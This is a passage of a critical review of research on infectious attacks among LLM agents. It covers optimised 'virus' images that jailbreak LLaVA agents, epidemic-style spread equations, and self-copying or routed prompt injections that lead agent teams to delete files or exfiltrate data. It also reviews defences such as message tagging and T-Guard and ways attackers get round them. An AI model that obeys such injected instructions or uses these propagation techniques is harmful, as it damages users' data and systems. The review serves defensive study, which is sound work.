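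Computing power limited the experiments. A run of 32 rounds with a million agents took nearly a month on eight A100 graphics processors. Each large run also tested only one harmful target, so the runs do not measure how the result varies between targets.

### Written words and text prompts infected nobody

Gu and colleagues compared their image with two attacks that need no optimisation, neither of which infected any agents. The first was a picture containing written instructions for the agent to select the picture, stop describing it and say the harmful sentence. The second was a forged chat record, placed in one agent's history and worded to persuade agents to produce harmful content and spread it.

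This is weak evidence that only optimised pixels can spread. The picture of written commands had a disadvantage in this design unrelated to how well models resist instructions. The questioner's model plans from the names of the pictures alone, so a request written inside a picture can't influence its choice. Retrieval depends on the CLIP score, and a picture of commands presumably matches a plan about a terrarium poorly. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the agents retrieved this picture, so it could have failed because they rarely retrieved it, because the model didn't follow the commands, or both.

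If the written instruction did reach the model, LLaVA-1.5 may have been too weak to follow it. It is a small open model and may not have read the words properly or recognised them as an instruction. The idea of putting instructions in an image came from GPT-4V, which sometimes treated words in a picture as commands that overrode its prompt. Written attacks do work on more capable models. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B is vulnerable to them, and Wu, Shah and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o.

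The failure of the forged chat record does not generalize either. Ma and colleagues cite a later attack, Troublemaker, in which malicious prompts did spread between agents. The null results are better evidence about LLaVA-1.5 and this retrieval step than about whether text can spread an attack. A fairer test would use a model that reads text well and would measure separately how often agents retrieve the injected text and how often they obey it.

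### What slowed the attack, and what didn't

Several images with very small alterations, either a frame narrower than six pixels or a pixel limit below 8, did not take over the population in the in-character chats. Gu and colleagues examined three of these failures, all with a four-pixel frame. The infection grew very slowly in one, dropped suddenly after spreading well at first in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

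The carriers in all three kept passing the image on but seldom produced the exact harmful text. Gu and colleagues suspect that the chats no longer resembled the ones used to build the image. That would also explain why a pixel limit of 4 was usually enough for Bailey and colleagues to force a fixed sentence from LLaVA. Their image had to work with only a single user instruction, while a virus image has to work with a role, a plan and a history that changes every round.

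Exact-match scoring makes the attack's failures look more complete than they were. Some agents replaced one insult in the target with another, and some added a name at the end or an irrelevant sentence about the colour of the sky. BLEU measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1, and at round 31 the outputs in the three cases averaged 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63 against their targets. An automatic toxicity rating gave similar values. Gu and colleagues rescored the runs, counting any output with a BLEU score above 0.5 as harmful, and concluded that their main results underestimate the attack. That conclusion is fair for offensive sentences, but an exact match is probably the better test for a function call, because software may reject a call with a stray sentence attached.

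Album size had a less obvious effect. With a six-pixel frame, the current infection rate at round 16 was 54% for albums of two pictures, 88% for albums of six and 78% for albums of ten. An album of two pictures loses the virus image after about four rounds. A larger album keeps it longer but also holds more ordinary pictures that might outscore it. Differences of a few percentage points mean little here, since the same ten-picture setting gave 81.5% in the main experiment. The drop at two pictures is much larger, and it appeared with all four alterations. But even with two pictures, the current rate passed 90% after about 23 rounds, so a small album only delays the outbreak.

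Longer chat histories didn't protect the agents either. Gu and colleagues built the image for histories of three records, then tested it on agents with up to fifteen. The current infection rate at round 16 rose from 78% to 87% with the six-pixel frame and fell from 85% to 78% with the pixel limit of 8.

The researchers also tested whether routine image processing would stop the spread, by randomly resizing, flipping and compressing pictures. The current infection rate still climbed to around 90% and then fluctuated. However, they had included the same kinds of processing when they built the image, and had doubled the largest alterations of the main experiment, to a 16-pixel frame or a limit of 32. A 16-pixel frame covers about 18% of the picture. The result shows that an attacker who expects the processing can build an image that survives it by making a more visible change, but not how well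 an image built without that preparation would spread.

Mixing models did little to protect the population. When half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP, almost all agents of both kinds were infected by the end. The attackers had built the image against both models, so the experiment did not test whether it would transfer to an unknown model. The attack also worked on populations that ran only InstructBLIP or only the larger version of LLaVA-1.5. Wu and colleagues also varied the retrieval module, randomly assigning each agent one of two VLMs and one of two image encoders. The image spread less well in this population, presumably because it had to work on every combination.

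### What the attacker must know and control

Wu and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to one agent, which they call "Patient Zero", and no access to any other. Because the agents share a VLM and a retrieval encoder, full access to one agent includes the parameters of the models that run all of them. In a mixed population, the attacker needs the parameters of every kind of model the image is meant to control.

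The attacker also needs examples of the agents' chats. Gu and colleagues got theirs from a separate clean system with the same instructions. Images built from more chats generally spread faster, but those built from fewer could still infect a significant share of the population. Finally, the attacker needs a way to put one picture into one agent's album. The attacker doesn't need to know the other agents' roles, histories or pictures, and has no influence over who meets whom.

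Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get all this by joining an open network with their own agent. Ma and colleagues call the setting "readily achievable in practical deployments", but that seems right only for systems built on models that anyone can download. If the agents run on a closed commercial model, the attacker has no gradient for the question and answer conditions and has to rely on images transferring from other models, which has worked poorly for this kind of image. Gu and colleagues mention another possible entry point, an altered app icon in the screenshots read by an agent operating a computer, but they didn't test it.

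### Reruns of the attack

Two later groups reproduced the outbreak as a baseline for their own defences, both mainly on LLaVA-1.5. Wu and colleagues ran it on 128 agents in 2025. Without a defence, the current infection rate peaked at 99% or more in all four of their settings. The rates before that peak are less certain, because two of the four rows in their results can't be right. At round 16, they show a current rate of 60.9% and a cumulative rate of 43.8%, but the cumulative rate can't be the lower of the two because it includes every agent that is currently misbehaving. The two rows are also nearly identical despite describing different alterations, so a copying error seems likely.

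The other two rows are consistent and show a slower outbreak than the original. At round 16, the current rate was 62.5% with an eight-pixel frame and 34.4% with a pixel limit of 8, compared with 86.6% and 82.2% in the 2024 experiment. If anything, the image should spread through a smaller population sooner, and Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues ran the attack in 2026, again on 128 agents but with four infected at the start. Between 58% and 65% of the agents had behaved harmfully by round 8, and all of them had by round 24. The attack spread this fast partly because 3% of the population carried the image at the start, against 0.4% in the original. Their image also took over the population at a pixel limit of 4, where Gu and colleagues had seen failures. Ma and colleagues also tested InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024.

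No one seems to have tested the attack on a model released in 2025 or 2026, but parts of it may still work. The optimised patches that Liu and colleagues made in 2026 usually made the open models they attacked produce the target text. This nearly meets the question and answer conditions for a single agent on a known page. A virus image would have to do the same across many agents with different roles and changing histories, and it would also have to be retrieved each time.

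## When an infection spreads and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues derived a rule for judging defences against their virus image, though they did not find a defence that stops it. The infection dies out if β, the chance that a questioner passes the image on, is no more than twice γ, the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The rule comes from a short equation that also predicts how fast the image spreads and how many agents end up carrying it. In one of their experiments, the predicted number of carriers is badly wrong, but for a reason that does not affect the rule.

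### The spread equation

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of a round. The simulation pairs *N* agents at random, which makes *N*/2 chats. A chat can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't. Under random pairing, this happens with probability *c*(1 − *c*), and the image then passes with probability β. The expected number of new carriers is therefore *N*/2 × β*c*(1 − *c*). Meanwhile, a share γ of the existing carriers lose the image. Dividing by *N* gives the change from one round to the next:

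$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2}-\gamma c_t$$

Ma and colleagues use the equation in this form. Gu and colleagues treat time as continuous, which makes it solvable:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c$$

The factor of one half is there because the image passes only from the agent that asks to the agent that answers, and a carrier asks in half its rounds on average. If both agents in a chat stored each other's images, the factor would disappear and the infection would spread twice as fast.

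The equation leaves out α, the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully. The share of agents misbehaving is α*c*, so a lower α makes the infection harder to see without slowing its spread. Gu and colleagues measure β as the rate at which questioners who carry the image retrieve it, because retrieval is the only step where the transfer can fail.

### Growth, plateau and extinction

When carriers are rare, nearly every answerer is clean, so 1 − *c* is close to one. In each round, a carrier then creates β/2 new carriers on average and has a chance γ of ceasing to be a carrier. The infection grows if β/2 > γ, or equivalently β > 2γ.

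As the infection grows, more of the chats are between two carriers and produce nothing new. Growth stops when gains equal losses, at

$$c^{*}=1-\frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, 75% of agents end up carrying the image. If α is 0.95, then 71.25% misbehave in any given round. The starting share does not affect this level, and an outbreak that starts above it shrinks towards it. Ma and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that the infection rate rises steadily whenever β exceeds 2γ and leads to "widespread compromise". With β = 0.12 and γ = 0.05, β exceeds 2γ, but the infection levels off at about 17%.

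Gu and colleagues checked these curves against a simulation of 16,384 agents and found a good fit. But β and γ were inputs to that simulation, so the fit confirms the algebra for large populations without showing that β and γ are constant for real agents.

Below the threshold, the infection shrinks exponentially. At the threshold it also shrinks, but very slowly. If half the agents initially carry the image, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the share in the solution falls to 25% after 20 rounds and to 5% after 180. A defence that only just meets the condition would leave many agents infected for a long time.

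Above the threshold, the time the image needs to reach a given share *c*<sub>T</sub> of agents, starting from one carrier, is

$$T=\frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N+\ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right]$$

Infection time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so a much larger population gives the defender very little extra time. With β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14, more rounds than infecting a million. The round-by-round version of the equation gives 17, because the number of carriers grows by half each round instead of compounding continuously.

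The equation describes the early growth of the observed outbreak fairly well. In the short chats, where nearly every transfer succeeded, 14% of the 256 agents were misbehaving at round 8 and 91% at round 16. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the round-by-round version of the equation gives 9% and 83%, and the continuous version gives 18% and 92%.

### How far a defence has to go

Gu and colleagues don't estimate γ for their albums, but their settings suggest it is roughly 0.05, because an album of ten pictures gains one every second round and so turns over in about 20 rounds. To stop the infection, β would have to fall to 0.1, which means that a virus image agents retrieve nine times out of ten would have to be retrieved only once in ten.

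An agent that picked from its ten pictures at random would also retrieve the virus image one time in ten. The two rates match because an album of *m* pictures turns over in about 2*m* rounds, so 2γ is 1/*m*, the chance of a random pick. An ordinary picture is copied about as fast as it drops out, and any picture with a lasting advantage in retrieval will spread. Changing the size of the album can't prevent this, unless the album holds only one picture, in which case no picture can have an advantage.

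A defender therefore has to take away the image's advantage or delete the image much sooner than the album would. With β = 0.9, deletion alone would require a γ of at least 0.45, which means carriers would keep the image for only about two rounds. Partial measures help less than they seem to. If every agent had a filter that caught the image four times out of five, β would fall from 0.9 to 0.18, which is still above the threshold, and by the equation about 44% of agents would go on carrying the image.

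The condition also assumes that β stays constant as the infection spreads, which is doubtful because harmful text in an agent's chat history can make the agent more likely to retrieve the virus image. A defence that brings β just under the limit in a test with few carriers could fail in a population whose histories already contain such text.

### The reproduction number and herd immunity

Epidemiologists express the same threshold as the basic reproduction number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, the average number of others that one case infects in a population where nobody is infected or immune. Here, a carrier keeps the image for about 1/γ rounds, asks in half of them, and succeeds with probability β:

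$$R_0=\frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is β/(2γ), so the condition β ≤ 2γ is the same as *R*<sub>0</sub> ≤ 1, and the plateau is 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, *R*<sub>0</sub> is 9.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, for unsafe plans that pass between agent sessions. In the simplest case, it is the number of sessions an affected session hands work to before it recovers or is isolated, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. When *R*<sub>0</sub> is below one, a single case can still infect a few others. The expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *R*<sub>0</sub>), or two agents at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. When *R*<sub>0</sub> is above one, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first few carriers may lose the infection before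 passing it on. Wu and colleagues warn that limited capacity and repeated contacts can shift the threshold, and that *R*<sub>0</sub> has to be measured in the deployed system because a benchmark of single handovers can't supply it.

Herd immunity follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a share *f* of the agents is fully resistant, meaning here that they never store the image or pass it on. Refusing to produce the harmful output isn't enough. The infection can now grow only among the rest, so the equation becomes

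$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-f-c)}{2}-\gamma c$$

When carriers are rare, each of them creates β(1 − *f*)/2 new carriers per round. The infection can't grow if this is no larger than γ, which requires

$$f\ge 1-\frac{2\gamma}{\beta}=1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the defender has to protect about 89% of the agents. The same share would carry the image in an undefended population, because the outbreak stops growing when eight in nine of the agents that carriers chat with already have the image or can't catch it.

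Protecting only 3% of the agents would barely affect the outcome, lowering *R*<sub>0</sub> from 9 to 8.7 and the share of carriers at the plateau from 89% to 86%. Protecting so few agents can work only if the protection spreads, as a cure image is meant to do.

The required share can be even higher when a carrier contacts several agents at once. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of a self-copying attack among agents that each contact five others per cycle. It assumes that 5% of infected agents are cleaned up per cycle and calculates an *R*<sub>0</sub> between 21 and 32, which would put the herd immunity threshold at 95% to 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed clean-up rate. If half of the infected agents were cleaned up per cycle, the same formula would give an *R*<sub>0</sub> between 1.6 and 2.4.

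Agents that lose the virus image can catch it again, so an outbreak among them leaves no immunity and, above the threshold, doesn't die out by itself. Balogh, Ódor and Karsai (2026), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes*, instead model diseases such as measles, where people who recover become immune. An epidemic of this kind runs out of people to infect and leaves some herd immunity.

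### Repeated exposure and the album of two

Gu and colleagues' runs with two-picture albums are a good test of the equation. Such an album turns over in about four rounds, so γ should be about 0.25. The plateau should then be 50%, even with β = 1.

With a six-pixel frame, 54% of agents were misbehaving at round 16, and the rate passed 90% at about round 23. The apparent close match at round 16 is a coincidence of timing, since the equation with γ = 0.25, starting from one carrier in 256, gives only about 11% at that point.

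γ falls as the infection spreads, so it should not be treated as constant. An agent whose album holds two pictures loses the virus image only after receiving two other pictures in a row. If another carrier sends it the virus image before then, a new copy enters the album and the agent again needs two other pictures in a row to lose it. This rarely happens early in an outbreak, when most questioners are clean. Once most questioners are carriers, an agent almost never receives two clean pictures in a row, and γ approaches zero.

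It is possible to work out the plateau with this effect included. An agent is clean if none of the last *m* pictures it received was the virus image. Each picture it receives is the virus image with probability β*c*, so once the infection has settled,

$$1-c=(1-\beta c)^m$$

The table compares the two versions with the simulation, which measured misbehaviour and not carriage.

| Album size | Plateau with constant γ (β = 1 / β = 0.9) | Plateau with renewed copies (β = 1 / β = 0.9) | Simulation, six-pixel frame |
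|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pictures | 50% / 44% | 100% / 99% | Passed 90% at about round 23 |
| 10 pictures | 90% / 89% | 100% / nearly 100% | 98% at round 24 |

The second version fits much better for both albums. Calculated round by round for the album of two, with β = 1, it gives 89% carriers at round 24, close to the observed share. But it gives only 28% at round 16, compared with the 54% observed. Chance pairings that favored the infection in the first few rounds may explain the difference, since the outbreak began with a single carrier.

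This correction does not change the extinction rule, because the threshold depends on what happens when carriers are rare, and renewed copies matter only when carriers are common. The corrected equation still has no solution above zero when β is at or below 1/*m*. The calculation of the resistant share also holds, since it too describes the start of an outbreak. But if a defense misses its target, more agents will be infected than the constant-γ equation predicts. With an album of two and β = 0.9, that equation predicts that fewer than half the agents will be infected, when nearly all of them would be.

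### Hubs, chains and fixed teams

The analysis so far assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet any other. Few deployed systems work like this, because developers usually decide which agents exchange messages. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) extend the threshold to fixed networks in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, using false claims as the infection. They put the exposure between every pair of agents into a matrix. When all agents are equally susceptible, the reproduction number is that susceptibility multiplied by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast an infection grows as agents repeatedly pass it on.

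The effect of extra links depends on how agents use them. If an agent sends each message to all its neighbours, every extra link adds exposure. In a network where every agent has *k* neighbours, the reproduction number is then proportional to *k*. If an agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, each extra link reduces the number sent over the others, and the reproduction number is the same for every network in which each agent has someone to send to. The simulation by Gu and colleagues is closer to the second case because each agent has one chat per round however many agents it could meet, so giving agents more possible partners shouldn't change the threshold.

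Niu and colleagues tested the first case on six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim with one agent, which had two, four or five neighbours. That agent misled 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others on average, respectively. The increase came from the number of contacts, since the share of exposed neighbours that adopted the claim stayed at one third. In the smaller set of tasks they followed to the end, the share of the other agents that adopted the claim rose from 20% to 33% and then stayed there. A team of six is too small for a reproduction number to predict much beyond the first step.

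The threshold is also less sharp in small populations. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents spread the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 0.64, which is below the threshold, and in 19.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 1.20, which is above it.

A hub, meaning an agent with many more links than the others, lowers the threshold when it sends messages to all its neighbours. For example, if a hub is linked to 16 agents that have no other links, the average number of links is less than two, but the largest eigenvalue is 4, the same as in a network where every agent has four neighbours. Each outer agent can infect only the hub, but the hub can infect all 16. If the hub could send only one message per round, it would not lower the threshold in this way.

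In a one-way chain, each agent passes its work to the next and nothing returns to an earlier agent. The eigenvalue is therefore zero and an infection can't sustain itself, but it can still go through the whole team once. If each handover in a chain of five agents passes on the infection with probability 0.9, an infection that starts with the first agent reaches the last one 66% of the time. The reproduction number is thus a poor guide to the damage in such a team. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits separate spread rates for five-agent teams arranged as a star, a one-way chain and a complete network, with a harmless codeword as the infection. This seems sensible, since a rate measured in one arrangement may not hold in another.

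Fixed neighbours usually make it harder for an infection to spread. A carrier in a fixed team keeps meeting the agent that infected it and others it has already infected, and those chats infect no one new. Suppose the image always passes in a chat and an infected agent never loses it. Under random pairing, the image spreads unless every agent is protected. If each agent instead has four fixed neighbours, assigned at random, an infected agent has three left to infect. Protecting a little more than two thirds of the agents at random then leaves fewer than one of those three exposed on average, and the outbreak stays local. If a team has no links to other teams, the infection can't leave it.

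Research on conventions among language models suggests the opposite. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, then added stubborn agents that always used the other. The agents followed response patterns extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For most of the models, it took fewer stubborn agents to change the convention in a fixed network than in a fully mixed population. But conventions spread differently from virus images. An agent changes its word after several interactions, so meeting the same stubborn neighbour repeatedly may help the new word spread. A virus image needs only one successful chat, so repeated meetings between the same agents are mostly wasted.

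The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the convention depended heavily on their location. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. Under the main rule for choosing who interacts, the hubs took part in about 12.6 times as many interactions as the least connected agents, so these results apply to systems where well-connected agents interact more often.

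Where that is true, a defender can use hubs as well. Balogh and colleagues compared immunity given to people at random with immunity left by an earlier epidemic, which tends to reach well-connected people first. In networks without geography, immunity from an epidemic always protected more of the people who were not immune themselves. Geography complicates this, because an epidemic also leaves immunity clustered in one area. In one example with six contacts per person and 43% immune, the largest connected group of unprotected people was 14% of the population after random vaccination and 31% after an epidemic. With eleven contacts, it was 55% after random vaccination and 51% after an epidemic. The 89% calculated for agents therefore applies to protection placed at random in a fully mixed population. In a system with busy hubs, defenders might need to protect a much smaller share of agents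 if they start with the hubs, and a larger share if they can't reach the hubs.

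## Injected instructions that pass between agents as text

Once an agent has described a virus image to another agent, retrieving the image less often or deleting it sooner no longer helps, because the attacker's message can then spread as text.

Suppose one agent reads the screen, a second plans, and a third runs commands on the computer. The user asks for a summary of a web page. A picture on the page contains a sentence that presents deleting a certain folder as part of the task. The first agent includes this sentence in its description of the page. The planner never receives the picture, but it treats the sentence in the description as a requirement and adds the deletion to the plan. The third agent follows the plan and deletes the folder.

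The instruction now exists in the picture, the description, the plan and the tool user's history. Deleting the picture removes only one of these four copies. An image filter has nothing to inspect after the first handover, because the instruction is then passed on as text. In the spread equation, deleting the picture raises γ for the picture but not for the text.

Optimised pixels can start the same chain, as in the captioner attack by Wu, Shah and colleagues. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, describe a similar route through LangManus, an open framework for building agent teams. A browser agent reads an instruction on a web page and reports it to a supervisor. The supervisor forwards it to a planner, which orders a file manager to delete a file.

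The attacker's instruction can become less effective as it passes between agents as text, because an agent usually summarises or rewords what it passes on, whereas software copies an image exactly. The attacks below deal with this problem in different ways, and different defences might stop them.

### A prompt that orders its own copying

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of a malicious prompt that instructs each agent to repeat it in full. The attacker hides the prompt in an email, a PDF or a web page. The prompt also overrides the agent's instructions, assigns jobs according to each agent's role, and includes a note to which agents can add data. To steal data, for example, an infected document reader passes the prompt to a database agent, which adds internal records to the note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the note to the attacker.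 In a scam, the last agent leaves out the copied prompt, so the user sees only the malicious message.

The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old. A document-reading agent passed its output through other agents, such as a strategist, a summariser and an editor. Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user requests with three goals (scams, malicious links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately. For comparison, they used a prompt that told the first agent to relay an instruction but contained no order to keep copying it.

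When all agents could read the full message history, the self-copying prompt had a 13.92% higher success rate than the simpler one on GPT-4o and was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5. Copying matters less in this setting because later agents can read the original prompt. In data theft with larger teams, the simpler prompt did better by 8.48% on average, probably because having to copy a long prompt gave the agents another chance to make a mistake.

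When agents messaged each other privately, so that each saw only part of the history from the agents before it, the self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often. A single agent that failed to copy the prompt broke the chain. The simpler prompt, which was not designed to copy itself, rarely got past the second agent.

GPT-4o was easier to exploit overall than GPT-3.5, even though it was better at recognising the attack. Among the failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o ignored the prompt in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often followed the prompt incorrectly, such as by copying only part of it. These mistakes gave it some protection that a more capable model wouldn't have.

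Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs. In each town, they first overwrote one agent's instructions. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. They conclude that the infection becomes more efficient in larger populations, because the number of turns per agent falls. But the spread equation predicts this fall for any infection above the threshold.

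Each agent retrieved the three memories with the highest combined score for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. It gave the malicious prompt an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the prompt included a line aimed at the rating model, its importance score rose to 10 and the infection took over the town. Like a virus image, the text spread only if agents retrieved it ahead of their other memories. The forged chat record that infected nobody in Gu and colleagues' experiment had no such advantage in retrieval.

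In a small test by Qiao and colleagues, three agents running Llama 3 8B shared a group chat. One revealed a secret, and the other two did not repeat it. This is weak evidence that self-copying attacks would fail, because each test had only three to five runs and nothing told the other agents to pass the secret on.

### Labelling messages by origin

Lee and Tiwari propose a defence called LLM tagging, in which the software puts the sender's name in front of every message from an agent. This lets the receiving model distinguish other agents' messages from the user's. On its own, tagging lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%.

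Tagging worked much better in combination with other safeguards. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request reduced the attack success rate to 3%. Nearly all attacks succeeded when the only safeguard was repeating the user's request around each agent's message ("sandwiching"), but only 16% did when tagging was added. No attack succeeded when tagging was combined with marking, where the software inserts a special symbol into agents' text to distinguish it from the user's.

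That zero may overstate how well the combination works. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari changed the malicious prompt to neutralise the symbol. They don't report a similar attempt to defeat the combination. They also wrote all their attacks by hand, and they note that automatically generated prompts can get past such defences.

A label also identifies only the last sender. In the three-agent example, the order to delete the folder would reach the tool user with an accurate "planner" tag, and the tool user is generally right to follow the planner's orders. To catch the attack, the label would have to record that this step of the plan came from a web page and stay attached after the planner reworded the step. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues instead try to counter malicious prompts by planting memories in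 the agents.

### Finding a route to the agent with the tools

Attacks designed for one agent can fail completely against a team. Liang and colleagues tried malicious pop-ups and a jailbreak that builds up over several turns. These worked on single agents in 37% to 77% of tests, but never made a team carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, the pop-up affected the browser agent, but the instruction did not reach the other agents.

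Their own attack uses the team's structure. The attacker first poses as a user and asks questions whose answers reveal which agents exist and who reports to whom. These questions recovered the structure with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. The attacker then chooses a route from an exposed agent to one with powerful tools, and writes a layered message in which forwarding the next layer looks like part of each agent's job. Rewording normally weakens an instruction, but it does less damage here because each agent has a plausible reason to keep its part.

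The message can enter through text in a file or through a visual element on a web page, sized and placed to attract the browser agent's attention. Across three frameworks and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1), visual elements compromised the first agent somewhat less often than text did, in 56% to 82% of runs compared with 68% to 94%. In both cases, the attack then continues through messages between agents.

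The final agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 40% to 78% of runs, counting visual and textual attacks together. The agents in between provided little protection. In Magentic-One with GPT-4o, for example, harmful instructions compromised the first agent in 60% of visual and 68% of textual attempts, and the last agent executed them in 42% to 54% of attempts, depending on the team's layout. The later agents stopped about a sixth to a third of the attacks that got past the first.

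Teams running GPT-4o executed harmful instructions in 40% to 54% of runs when the message followed a route planned from the team's layout, compared with 2% to 8% when the compromised agent sent it everywhere. Teams with a central hub were generally the easiest to compromise because the hub relayed the message directly. In chains and densely connected teams, more agents could reword or reject it.

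The attack also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios on two popular applications, one for research and one for financial trading, although the attacker had up to ten rounds to improve each message. In two of the failures, the malicious text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the software converted the input into a table of numerical market indicators, which left almost no room for an instruction. This suggests that having agents exchange numbers and fixed fields instead of free text is a simple defence where the work allows it.

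### T-Guard and the choice of whom to trust

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called T-Guard, which starts where an image becomes text. A validator checks whether the text an exposed agent wrote matches the image it received. T-Guard then updates a trust score for every agent, based on the links between them, and limits the ability of low-scoring agents to take risky actions, such as changing important files or messaging other agents.

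In 1,000 runs, half of them with attacks, the validator detected 95% to 98% of textual attacks and 91% to 93% of visual ones. It wrongly flagged 2.5% to 4.9% of harmless inputs. These false alarms would be a nuisance in practice, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. If one input in a thousand were malicious, about 39 out of 40 alarms would be false.

On Magentic-One with GPT-4o, the only setting tested, T-Guard lowered the average attack success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, so it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The headline figure of 94.8% of attacks blocked is higher because it includes attacks that would have failed without T-Guard. T-Guard reduced the system's throughput by about 8%.

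The main doubt is how well T-Guard would withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Comparing the picture with the text describing it should work well against optimised pixels, because the description then contains something the picture does not show. It should work less well against words in the picture, because an agent that copies out a malicious sentence has described the picture accurately. The reported tests did not include attacks redesigned to exploit this weakness.

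*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models agents that adjust their opinions to those of their neighbours and finds that a single stubborn or persuasive agent can sway a whole network. Making all agents harder to influence protects them but also makes it harder for them to agree. The paper's proposed defence, like T-Guard, instead reduces the influence of individual agents that prove unreliable.

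### Whether corrupted reasoning lasts longer

An attacker with access to the team of agents itself can do more than plant text on a web page. Zhou and colleagues, whose image attacks were described earlier, also attacked the messages between agents and the agents' step-by-step reasoning. They tested the full framework, called HAM3, on 5,984 questions about images, with five models and three ways of organising the agents' reasoning.

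The table lists the most successful attack of each kind against teams that alternate reasoning with actions, which is the most vulnerable arrangement. A shared error means several agents gave the same or matching wrong answers.

| What the attacker changed | Success, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Success, GPT-4o | Failures that were shared errors, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text entering the team | 60.8% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
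| Messages and links between agents | 65.0% | 49.0% | 49.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 78.3% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Zhou and colleagues claim that interference with reasoning is more persistent, more covert and more influential across the system than altered content. Their experiment supports only the claim that it causes wrong answers more often. It did not measure persistence, because it scored each question separately and did not follow agents after the attack ended. Errors were shared about equally often whether the attacker changed the input or the reasoning, so the results do not show greater influence across the system. The only measure related to concealment was how well an altered image matched its altered text, and it applied only to attacks on the input.

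The higher success rate is also partly due to the attacker's greater access. Inserting steps into an agent's reasoning influences its answer much more directly than placing a picture on a web page. To test whether the effect persists, an experimenter could corrupt one agent once and then, without interfering again, count how many later tasks the team gets wrong.

Several agents may have looked at the same altered picture and made the same mistake independently, so the shared errors don't show that the image attack travelled between agents as text. To tell which happened, the experimenter would have to show the picture to only one agent.

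### A bias without malicious text

All these attacks leave instructions in the messages, where a filter could look for them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to spread a bias without such instructions. They used subliminal prompting, in which telling a language model to favour a certain number can make it more likely to favour something apparently unrelated. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to favour 613, for example, increased its preference for lions. The researchers found such numbers by trying all 1,000 three-digit combinations.

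Six agents then talked in a chain. The first had instructions to favour the number and spread its preference, while the others had ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations in which an agent had named the target animal, which were less than 1% of the total.

With the most effective number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as an untouched model, and the sixth 9.4 times as often. These factors are large partly because the untouched model rarely named lions. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the untouched model must have named them in less than 0.1% of answers, and the sixth agent in less than 0.7%. Random numbers also raised the rate, and compared with them, the effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

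The effect on truthfulness was smaller still. An experiment with a chain of three agents compared numbers that made the model answer factual questions more accurately with numbers that made it less accurate. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Discussing any number lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to between about 71% and 74%. The subtitle of the version listed for the ICML conference, *Thought Virus*, replaces the earlier version's "misalignment" with "biases", which seems a better description.

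For filters, the principle behind this result matters more than the size of the effect. A filter that searches messages for harmful content would find none, and rewording the messages may not remove the bias, since the agents already reworded them at each step. But Weckbecker and colleagues did not test a filter. The number appears openly in the messages, so a check for irrelevant material might well flag agents on a coding project praising 613. The link between number and animal also depends on the model, so a team of different models should weaken the effect. To catch hidden biases, a defender would have to test the agents' behaviour, for example by asking them the same questions before and after they work together.

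### Persuasion and the newer models

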